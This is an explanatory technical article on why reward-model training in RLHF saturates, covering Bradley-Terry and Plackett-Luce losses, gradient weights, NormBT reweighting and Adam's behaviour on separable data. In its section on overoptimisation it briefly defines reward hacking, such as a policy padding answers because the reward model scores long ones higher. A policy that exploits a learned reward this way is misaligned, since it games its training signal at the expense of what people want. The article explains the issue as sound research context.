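# Saturation in reward-model training: why preference-learning updates shrink and what follows

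## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict those comparisons, and the language model learns to write answers that the second network scores highly. The method suits goals that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as a clear explanation or a helpful tone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the modern form to 2017, when researchers trained agents on Atari games by asking people to choose between stretches of play. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained by nearly the same procedure as its earlier model InstructGPT.

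The second network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. As its scores come to agree with the human rankings, each further comparison changes the model less, until it reaches saturation, where training has almost no effect on the loss.

### From a ranking to a score

Suppose a model that can already answer questions is given the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and three responses are sampled. Response A is correct and simple, B is correct but full of physics terms, and C is wrong. An annotator ranks them A, B, C, but does not score them or record how much better A is than B. InstructGPT's developers collected rankings of four to nine responses for each of about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert.

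The usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Write r(A), r(B) and r(C) for the three numbers. Training needs a formula that links them to the chance of each human choice, and for two responses the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = σ(Δ)

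Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the score gap Δ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 for paired comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes its original use as ranking sports teams.

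The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what the annotator actually chose:

L = −log σ(Δ)

Minimizing this loss, averaged over the dataset, is ordinary maximum likelihood. A network that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, on every pair.

Sun and colleagues state what the formula assumes about annotators. Every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the larger sum, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. If the true utilities differ by 1, about 27% of annotators then choose the worse response. If the bias differences followed a Gaussian distribution instead, the same reasoning would give Thurstone's 1927 model. The logistic distribution is a modelling choice, made partly for convenience, and using it doesn't require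 believing that annotators disagree in exactly this pattern.

For a ranking of three or more responses, the Plackett-Luce model applies the same idea repeatedly. Its starting point is a rule that Duncan Luce set out in 1959, by which the chance of choosing an option from a set is proportional to that option's strength. Robin Plackett's 1975 paper carried the idea to complete orderings. The model picks a winner from the whole set, removes it, picks a winner from what remains, and so on:

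P(A, B, C) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))] × exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C))]

Each factor is a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For K responses there are K − 1 factors that matter, since the last item has no competitor, and with K = 2 the formula is Bradley-Terry again. The loss is once more the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

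L = −Σₖ log [ exp(r(yₖ)) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(r(yⱼ)) ]

where yₖ is the response in the k-th place. There is an equivalent picture, which Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, use: add independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and sort the results. The ordering that comes out follows the Plackett-Luce probabilities.

Suppose the scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The first factor is 0.67 and the second is 0.73, so the model gives the annotator's ranking a probability of 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. Before training, with all scores equal, each of the six orderings had probability 1/6 and the loss was 1.79.

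A developer can also break the ranking into its three pairs and use the Bradley-Terry loss on each. InstructGPT's developers did this and found that shuffling the pairs freely through the dataset made the reward model overfit, because pairs from one prompt are strongly correlated. They instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses. The early open models Starling 7B and 34B were trained with a Plackett-Luce loss on the whole ranking.

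A response in a reward-model dataset typically appears in only one comparison, whereas Sun and colleagues point out that in a public arena where people compare chatbots, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 for each model. One comparison is too little for any method to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to infer scores from features that responses share. Each response's score therefore depends on many comparisons that didn't include it. For example, training on a comparison between answers about the sky also shifts the scores of answers about the sea.

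### Only gaps are learned

Add the same constant c to all three scores. Every exponential in the formulas grows by the factor exp(c), above and below the line alike, and the factor cancels:

exp(r(A) + c) / [exp(r(A) + c) + exp(r(B) + c)] = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Only the gaps between scores have meaning, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 fit the annotator's ranking exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0. The constant added to the scores may differ from prompt to prompt, because the annotator only compares responses to the same prompt. When theorists need a unique answer, they fix one score. For example, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) sets the last option's score to zero.

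Doubling the scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the responses in the same order but lowers the loss from 0.72 to 0.27. Ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, is 100 per cent in both cases.

### Training the policy on the scores

The language model now becomes the policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It samples responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts for this stage. Annotators do not rank these responses, so the policy learns from the reward model's scores instead.

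Left to itself, the policy could drift anywhere the scores are high. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. For one prompt the objective is

maximise over π:  E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses y drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)); it is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The weight β sets the price of moving away, so a larger β holds the policy closer to its start.

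This problem has an exact solution, which Zhu and colleagues write with the symbol λ for 1/β:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The number Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the solution gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

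If A, B and C were the only possible responses, and the reference policy produced them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the best policy would produce them with probabilities of roughly 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. Adding a constant to all the scores would again leave the best policy unchanged, since it multiplies Z and every term in it by the same factor. Real training only approaches this optimum, because the policy is a network trained for a limited number of steps on sampled data.

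Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and scores a response y as β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). This score can replace the reward because, by the rearranged solution above, the two differ only by β log Z, which is constant for a given prompt and so cancels in the gap between two scores.

### Learned rewards beside automatic checks

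Much reinforcement learning on language models no longer needs a reward model, because a program can test code or compare a mathematical answer with the known one. Learned preference rewards are still used where no such check exists. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on its model, describes a main stage with 21 training environments, from mathematics and code to safety and chat. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied scores throughout that stage and again in a separate RLHF stage near the end, which was meant to improve instruction-following, robustness and quality of interaction. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with a simpler stage in which the policy maximises the raw score of a publicly available reward model, minus a penalty for length.

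There are exceptions in both directions. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used no reward model, because a program could check the answers to every prompt in the corpus and the developers feared that noise from a learned scorer would swamp the training signal. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) mixed mathematics and chat prompts, scored responses to both with one learned reward model, and kept the gains in mathematics and most of the gains in open-ended conversation.

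Nvidia's reward model is generative: it writes out a judgement in words before giving a verdict, and it was not trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies this choice by citing work in which generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and lower the risk of reward hacking. But Lambert notes that generative models tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. The mathematics of saturation set out here applies to scalar reward models and DPO, and a generative reward model would need its own analysis.

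### A loss that has gone flat

A learned score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. To check whether a policy has improved, researchers use a gold reward, which is a better measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements. Overoptimisation is continued training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. According to Zhu and colleagues, the gold reward usually rises while the policy is still close to its starting point, then falls as training continues.

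Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a policy high scores in a way the reward was not meant to favour, such as padding answers because the reward model scores long ones higher. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that a learned reward is easier to hack than a program that runs tests, because the learned reward is an approximation with exploitable flaws.

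Saturation occurs in the earlier stage, when the scores are fitted. It is the state in which the loss has almost no gradient (the slope the optimiser uses to compute each update) because the score gaps on the training comparisons are large and have the right sign. On a training chart, the loss curve has levelled out and ranking accuracy is near its ceiling, so training appears to be finished.

A training loss that has stopped falling does not prove that the scores have settled, or that a policy trained on them would stop changing. In the sky example, scores of 10, 5 and 0 give a loss of about 0.013 on the annotator's ranking, and scores of 20, 10 and 0 give about 0.0001. That difference is too small to notice on a chart that began at 1.79, but every gap between the scores has doubled, and those gaps sit inside an exponential in the formula for the best policy.

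It also doesn't prove that the policy is good. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of the first option with the second, but only one of the first with the third. That one comparison favours the third option with probability 0.27, and when it does, the scores that minimise the loss put the third option infinitely far above the first.

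## Why updates shrink as the ranking becomes correct

Training changes a reward model by following the gradient of its loss. When the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is small, a comparison pushes the two scores only weakly. How far the network's weights then move also depends on how similar the network's internal representations of the two responses are, and on how the optimiser turns the gradient into a weight change.

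### The push on a single pair

For one comparison the Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(Δ). The logistic function has the derivative σ(z) · (1 − σ(z)), and 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z), so

dL/dΔ = −σ(Δ) · σ(−Δ) / σ(Δ) = −σ(−Δ)

The minus sign means that gradient descent widens the gap. The loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down with the same weight, σ(−Δ), which is the probability the model assigns to the response the annotator rejected.

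| Score gap Δ | Order of the pair | Loss | Weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | wrong | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | wrong | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | tied | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | right | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 2 | right | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | right | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | right | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Nothing special happens at the point where the order becomes right. A pair with a gap of 0.1 is in the correct order and still has a weight of 0.475, only 5 per cent below that of a tie. If every pair in a dataset had a gap of 0.1, ranking accuracy would be 100 per cent, the loss would have fallen only from 0.693 to 0.644, and the gradient would be almost as strong as at the start. (Hinge, squared and margin losses weaken at other points.)

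When the gap is large, the loss and the weight are both close to exp(−Δ), so each of the last two rows of the table shows the same number for both. Increasing the gap by one unit then divides both by about 2.7. The weight falls by a factor of about 11,000 as the gap grows from 0 to 10.

When the model ranks a pair wrongly, the weight levels off at 1 as the gap grows, so even the worst error pushes at most twice as hard as a tie. A single error can still outweigh many saturated pairs. Suppose that in a batch of 1,000 comparisons, 999 have a gap of 10 and one has a gap of −2. The 999 correct pairs have a combined weight of 0.045, while the wrong pair has a weight of 0.881, or 95 per cent of the total. The average weight is below 0.001, so the loss curve looks flat and the average gradient looks negligible, but almost all of the remaining gradient comes from the wrong pair. That pair may be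 a hard case that the model has yet to learn, or it may equally be a labelling mistake. If an annotator clicked the wrong button on a pair that the model separates by 5, the mislabelled pair pushes 148 times as hard as a correctly labelled pair with the same separation.

The average gradient can also be zero without any saturation, when annotators disagree. Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefers the first. The average gradient on the gap Δ is then −(p − σ(Δ)), which is zero when the model's predicted probability, σ(Δ), equals p. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), a study of which response pairs to send to annotators, expresses the same point as a difference between σ of the true reward gap and σ of the learned one. If the true gap is 2 and the model has learned it exactly, 88 per cent of the labels widen the gap with a weight of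 0.119 and 12 per cent narrow it with a weight of 0.881, so the two cancel. Each label still produces a gradient, but the average is zero because the learned gap is correct. Each pair typically gets only one label, so only labels on similar pairs can balance it. Where they don't, the gap keeps growing.

### A ranking saturates one choice at a time

The Plackett-Luce loss is a sum with one term for each successive choice. The term for the k-th choice is

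Lₖ = −r(yₖ) + log Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(r(yⱼ))

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to the score of a remaining response i gives pₖ(i), the softmax probability of choosing i at that point. The loss also contains −r(yₖ) for the response the annotator chose, so that response's gradient is pₖ − 1. Every other remaining response has gradient +pₖ(i), and responses already placed have none. The gradients within each choice add up to zero, so the loss pushes the chosen response's score up by exactly as much as it pushes the other remaining scores down in total.

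Adding up the choices in which a response takes part gives its total gradient. For the response in place i, where i is not the last place, this is

∂L/∂r(yᵢ) = p₁(i) + p₂(i) + … + pᵢ(i) − 1

The last response has no −1 because it never wins a choice. Holý and Zouhar (2021) derive the same formula for a model of ice hockey championships in *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics*. Their signs are reversed because they maximise the log-likelihood, whereas a loss is its negative. With two responses, the formula becomes σ(Δ) − 1, the Bradley-Terry gradient.

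If the model in the sky example scores A at 4, B at 2 and C at 0, its ranking matches the annotator's. For the choice from the full set, it assigns a probability of 0.867 to A, 0.117 to B and 0.016 to C. For the next choice, between B and C, it assigns 0.881 to B.

| Response | Gradient from choosing A among A, B, C | Gradient from choosing B over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 4) | −0.133 | none | −0.133 |
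| B (score 2) | +0.117 | −0.119 | −0.002 |
| C (score 0) | +0.016 | +0.119 | +0.135 |

Holý and Zouhar work through the same case with strengths of 2, 0 and −2. The gaps between the strengths are the same, so the gradients are the same apart from the sign.

B's total gradient is seventy times smaller than A's because two opposing pushes of ordinary size nearly cancel, so the small total doesn't mean that training has finished with B. The choice of A lowers B's score, because B's score is the closest to A's, and the choice between B and C raises it. Moving B's score in either direction would make the gradient larger in magnitude: it would be +0.104 at a score of 2.5 and −0.108 at 1.5. A change in another score can have a similar effect. If training on other comparisons raised A's score to 6 and B's stayed the same, B's gradient would become −0.101.

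The curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as a score moves, distinguishes balance from saturation. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that when scores are linear in the parameters, the curvature of the Plackett-Luce loss is a sum of covariances, one for each choice. None of these can be negative, so they cannot cancel as gradients can. In the example, B's score has the smallest gradient of the three but the largest curvature, about 0.21 compared with 0.12 for both A and C. In a saturated ranking, the gradient and the curvature would both be close to zero.

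The effect remains when the ranking is broken into pairs, as in InstructGPT. The pairs A–B and B–C each have a gap of 2 and a weight of 0.119. The first pushes B down and the second pushes it up by the same amount, so they cancel exactly. The same happens to any response midway between two others.

If the annotator's ranking is still A, B, C, but B now has a score of 0 and C a score of 2, the model still puts A first with probability 0.867, so A's gradient stays at −0.133. But the model now ranks B and C in the wrong order. It gives B a probability of only 0.119 in the choice between them, which contributes −0.881 to B's gradient and +0.881 to C's. Adding the smaller contributions from the choice of A brings the totals to −0.865 for B and +0.998 for C.

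A ranking loss can therefore saturate for the top choice while lower choices still produce gradients. If the model scores the best response far above the rest, the first choice contributes almost no gradient, however the model orders the other responses. Later choices still contribute a full-strength gradient wherever the model gets them wrong. A chart of only how often the model picks the annotator's favourite would not show this.

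Holý and Zouhar also show that the gradient of the loss for a response in place r lies between −1 and r − 1, or between 0 and K − 1 for the last of K responses. As the gaps between scores widen, each gradient approaches a whole number, which is zero for a response that the model handles correctly at every choice and otherwise a tally of the choices in which the model has gone wrong. If the scores for A, B and C were 4, 2 and 0 but the annotator had ranked C first, B second and A last, the model would wrongly favour A at both choices, and A's gradient would be +1.75, close to its limit of 2.

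The weight also depends on the length of the list. If the preferred response leads each of m rivals by the same gap Δ, the weight on it is σ(log m − Δ), so having m rivals instead of one has the same effect as reducing the gap by log m. A lead of 2 over one rival leaves a weight of 0.119, but the same lead over eight rivals, the most that an InstructGPT ranking could contain, leaves a weight of 0.52. With a lead of 5, the weights are 0.007 and 0.051. For the same gaps, the first choice in a long ranking therefore saturates later than a single pair does, while the last choice, which is between two responses, saturates just as a pair does.

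### From scores to the network's weights

Everything so far concerns the scores, but an optimiser changes the network's weights, and the scores move as a result. The chain rule connects the two. Writing θ for all the weights, r₊ for the preferred response's score and r₋ for the rejected one's,

∇L = −σ(−Δ) · ∇(r₊ − r₋)

where both gradients are with respect to θ. The factor on the right measures how sensitive the gap is to the weights. A pair can therefore have a small gradient because its gap is wide or because the network has trouble telling the two responses apart, and only the first of these is saturation.

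Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) analyze this sensitivity in *When Distance Distracts*, an ICML paper. The score is r = u · h + b, where the vector h is the network's internal state at the last token, and u and b are parameters of the scoring layer. Let D be the distance between the internal states of the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient with respect to u has size exactly σ(−Δ) · D. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit that is also proportional to σ(−Δ) · D, assuming that weight changes affect two responses similarly if their final states are similar.

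That assumption may not hold, so they checked it in two models. In the 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2b-it, the correlation between D and the full sensitivity was 0.93. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training and 0.93 after some training. The distance in the final layer is thus a good stand-in for sensitivity in these two models, though less so in the early steps of Llama's reward-model training.

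A pair's gradient on the scoring layer depends on its weight and on the distance between its internal states, and either factor can easily outweigh the other. A wrongly ordered pair with a gap of −2 has 7.4 times the weight of a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 2. But if the correct pair's internal states are more than 7.4 times as far apart as the wrong pair's, the correct pair produces the larger gradient, although the model has much less to learn from it.

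Distance has an even stronger effect on the gap. If one step of gradient descent with step size η changes only u, the pair's gap changes by η · σ(−Δ) · D², because the distance scales both the size of the step and how much a given step changes the gap. If two pairs have the same weight but distances of 1 and 0.1, the closer pair's gap changes one hundredth as much.

Close pairs are also hard to saturate. The gap is u multiplied by the difference between the internal states, so its size cannot exceed the length of u times D. If u has length 1 and D is 0.1, the gap is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the weight is between 0.475 and 0.525. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pair's scores therefore stays at about half its maximum, but the network's parameters hardly change. A small parameter gradient on such a pair means that the model has barely begun to separate the two responses.

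Xie and colleagues measured how much the distance affects the gradient. They sorted pairs into bins with nearly the same score gap, so that σ(−Δ) was almost constant within a bin, and computed the gradient for each pair. Within every bin, the gradient grew steadily with distance. This is good evidence that distance affects the gradient, since the model's error barely varies within a bin.

They then looked at RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled comparisons in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average gradients and the smallest distances. A Safety pair often contains a refusal and a compliant answer, which the network represents very differently, while a Reasoning pair may contain a correct program and a copy with one error. In one example, two programs that differ by a single letter are meant to find the largest prime factor of a number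 n. The correct one tests whether each candidate divisor j is prime, and the faulty one tests n instead. A reward model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss ranked this pair wrongly, even though wrongly ranked pairs get a weight above 0.5. The category averages are weaker evidence than the bins because the model's error also varies between categories.

### Removing distance from the update

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/D, where D is the pair's distance and μ is the average distance over recent batches. μ is a running average because the distances drift as the network trains. The optimiser treats μ/D as a constant, so the network cannot lower its loss just by changing the distance. A pair at the average distance keeps its ordinary update, a closer pair gets a larger one, and a more distant pair gets a smaller one. The size of the gradient on the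 scoring layer becomes μ · σ(−Δ), which no longer depends on the pair's distance.

NormBT keeps the factor σ(−Δ), so a pair with a gap of 10 still has a negligible gradient unless its distance is thousands of times below average, which is very unlikely with such a wide gap. The method evens out how strongly the model learns from pairs with the same error, but it does not prevent saturation.

The experiments used two base models and two datasets of about 80,000 comparisons each. One dataset is a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which pools several open sources, and the other is Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a curated collection. The figures are the ranking accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent, that Xie and colleagues report.

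| Base model | Training data | Average, Bradley-Terry | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, Bradley-Terry | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

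The average rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Almost all of the improvement came from Reasoning, as the analysis predicts, with a mean gain of 5.3 points in that category. When Xie and colleagues examined the comparisons on which the two kinds of model disagreed, NormBT's advantage was also largest among the closest pairs. Scores fell in some other categories. With Llama and the Skywork data, Chat fell from 86.0 to 83.8 and Safety from 89.9 to 88.8.

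A repeat of the first comparison used five random seeds and 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The Reasoning score rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points and the average by 1.5 ± 0.6. The other three categories changed by about half a point or less. The gain on Reasoning is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The baselines included two methods that use the annotators' ratings to set a margin between the responses, and label smoothing, which trains towards a probability slightly below 1. With gemma and Unified-Feedback, the two margin methods averaged 71.2 and 72.5 and label smoothing averaged 70.0, against 73.6 for NormBT. Label smoothing had the lowest Reasoning score, at 72.3. This fits the analysis, because label smoothing shrinks the update for every pair, including pairs whose updates are already small.

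Two simpler changes recovered about half of NormBT's gain on Reasoning in that setting. Multiplying the loss by the rated margin gave an accuracy of 78.1, and capping each batch's gradient at 5 gave 78.0. A cap on the whole batch doesn't rebalance the pairs inside it, so part of the improvement may come from steadier training. Without the running average, Reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0, ten points below plain Bradley-Terry.

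Xie and colleagues also tested whether the reward models pick better answers. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled up to 402 responses, took the one a reward model scored highest, and scored it with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold reward. Responses selected with NormBT scored higher than those selected with any baseline. But the gold model was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, which also supplied the smaller models' training pairs, so it may share their mistakes. The researchers did not train a policy on the scores.

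The main objection to NormBT is that it amplifies updates from close pairs whether the responses differ in a subtle but important way or are near-duplicates that the annotator chose between almost at random. Xie and colleagues accept this but reply that their datasets contain few uninformative pairs, partly because they removed pairs with identical ratings. The reweighting could easily do harm on noisier data. Their analysis also covers only the size of each gradient, but the combined update depends on direction too, because even large gradients cancel when they point in opposite directions.

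### What the optimiser does with a small gradient

In these experiments the optimiser was stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which moves the weights in proportion to a running sum of recent gradients. If all the gradients shrink by a factor of a thousand, so do the steps. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, behaves differently. For every weight in the network it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it moves the weight by

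step = −η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, m and √v both become a thousand times smaller, and their ratio stays the same. As long as ε is negligible, a weight whose gradient keeps a constant sign and size moves by about η at each step, whether that gradient is 0.1 or 0.00001.

The same is true of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, for a single pair. The curvature in the gap is σ(Δ) · σ(−Δ), so the Newton step is 1/σ(Δ), which is 2 at a tie and approaches 1 as the gap widens. The step does not vanish because the gradient and the curvature approach zero at the same rate.

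Proofs exist for the simple case in which the network below the scoring layer is frozen. Training the layer on comparisons is then ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between the two internal states as the input. The data are separable if some vector u puts every training pair in the right order. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) analyses Adam on separable logistic regression with ε set to zero. After an initial period, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−γS/4), where S is the sum of the learning rates used since then and γ measures how cleanly the data can be separated. Each equal increase in S lowers this bound by the same factor, however small the gradients have become.

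Suppose the gap Δ of a single pair is the only parameter and the learning rate is 0.1. Widening the gap from 10 to 11 would take ten updates if every step were the full 0.1. Plain gradient descent needs about 380,000, because each of its steps is only about 0.1 · exp(−Δ).

The optimiser also influences which features the scores depend on. Many vectors u may rank every training pair correctly, and Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam without ε tends towards the one with the widest worst-case gap relative to its largest entry. Gradient descent tends towards the one with the widest worst-case gap relative to its Euclidean length. These two vectors can rank new responses differently even when both rank every training pair correctly.

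Adam's steps start to shrink when the gradients approach ε, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, a standard neural-network library. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁵ gives 99.9 per cent of a full step, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ gives half, and a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ gives 1 per cent. Once gradients are far below ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed multiplier of 1/ε. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that with learning rates proportional to 1/√t, where t counts the updates, the number of updates before this change grows only as the square of log(1/ε). At that point the weights still point almost exactly where Adam without ε would have taken them. Turning them noticeably towards the solution that gradient descent would approach takes far more updates, a number that grows as a power of 1/ε.

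Zhang and colleagues leave ε out of their analysis, arguing that people seldom train long enough to reach it. That seems right for a single parameter, since the weight σ(−Δ) does not fall to 10⁻⁸ until the gap is about 18. A large network may get there much sooner because its gradient is spread over so many parameters. Suppose the gradient has a total size of 1 when the pairs are tied, spread evenly over two billion parameters. Each entry is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and it reaches 10⁻⁸ when the gap is about 8.4. Real gradients are far from even, so some parameters would stop responding early and others would keep getting full-size updates.

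Adam is also limited by how slowly its average v adapts. At the common decay rate of 0.999, v reflects roughly the last thousand updates, but one pass over 80,000 comparisons in batches of 256 takes only about 312. If a weight's gradient is 0.5 for the first 100 updates and 0.005 for the rest, √v is still about 0.27 at the end of the run, because the large early gradients dominate the average. The step is then about 2 per cent of its full size, compared with 1 per cent under plain gradient descent. In a run this short, Adam does little to offset a sudden drop in the gradient. Its steps recover only if the gradient declines gradually or the run is longer. The learning rate is a further limit, since most schedules lower it towards zero by the end, and rescaling the gradient does not make up for that.

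Adam also adjusts the step size for each weight, not for each pair, so it does not undo the saturation of individual pairs. In the batch of 1,000 comparisons with one wrong pair, Adam can enlarge the step, but that pair still supplies 95 per cent of the gradient. For the same reason, Adam does not correct the imbalance between close and distant pairs that Xie and colleagues describe, although their results do not show how much NormBT would help under Adam.

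Both groups' proofs for Adam assume that every update uses the whole dataset. Reward models train on small batches, and that can change the outcome. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) analyses Adam with one example per update and constructs datasets on which Adam reaches the same solution as gradient descent. The full-batch results still show that Adam can move the scores a long way once the loss has flattened, but they are a poor guide to which solution a particular reward model will reach.

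Further movement does not necessarily improve the model. Fan and Szepesvári find that the slow turn after Adam's change of behaviour can raise or lower accuracy on new data, depending on how the data are distributed. By this stage, the model already classifies every training example correctly.

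## Why scores keep growing after the ranking is correct

If every label on a pair favours the same response, the Bradley-Terry loss −log σ(Δ) keeps falling towards zero as the score gap Δ widens, so no finite gap minimises it. When annotators disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, where σ(Δ) equals the share p who prefer the first response. That gap is 2.2 for p = 0.9, 4.6 for p = 0.99 and infinite for p = 1. A pair with a single label has p = 1, even if a second annotator would have disagreed.

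### The growth of a single gap

Suppose the gap Δ is the only parameter and the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous. Let t be the training time, meaning the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. The gap then grows at a rate equal to the pair's weight:

dΔ/dt = σ(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + e^Δ and integrating from Δ = 0 at t = 0 gives

Δ + e^Δ = t + 1

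The exponential soon dominates the left side, and from then on Δ is close to log t.

| Training time t | Score gap Δ | Predicted probability σ(Δ) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.496 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.9990 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 |

The gap grows without limit but ever more slowly, with each tenfold increase in training time adding about 2.3. Between t = 100 and t = 10,000 the gap doubles, while the loss falls by 0.01, or 1.5 per cent of its starting value.

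In a network, different pairs move along this curve at different speeds. If only the scoring layer trains and the pairs don't affect one another, a pair whose internal states are a distance D apart behaves at time t as if it had trained for D² · t. Two pairs with distances of 1 and 0.1 therefore end up with score gaps that differ by log 100, or about 4.6, even if annotators would be equally sure about both.

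### Many pairs and one scoring vector

A scoring layer has to fit all the pairs with a single vector u. If some u puts every training pair in the right order, then doubling u doubles every gap and lowers the loss, so again no finite u minimises it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in this case. The length of u grows without limit, in proportion to log t, while its direction settles. In symbols,

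u(t) = û · log t + remainder

where û is the shortest vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1, and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of û is the maximum-margin direction, the one that makes the narrowest training gap as wide as possible for a vector of fixed length.

The pairs with the narrowest gaps determine this direction because a pair's weight falls exponentially as its gap grows. If two pairs have gaps of 5 and 10, the first has about 150 times the weight of the second. If u then doubles in length, the gaps become 10 and 20 and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Late in training, almost the whole gradient comes from the pairs with the narrowest gaps, and u turns to widen those gaps. A mislabelled pair that the model has fitted is likely to be one of these pairs.

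The weight vector's direction changes very slowly. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that with a fixed step size the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/log t, so halving the remaining gap requires squaring the training time. For linear models with an exponential loss, they prove that increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient improves the rate to log(t)/√t. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep-learning theory, also describes late training as mostly lengthening the vector while its direction slowly rotates.

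The rotation can be useful because some directions that rank every training pair correctly generalise much better than others. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), standard bounds imply that a predictor with a large margin generalises well. Soudry and colleagues give this as a reason to keep training after the training error reaches zero, even if the validation loss is rising.

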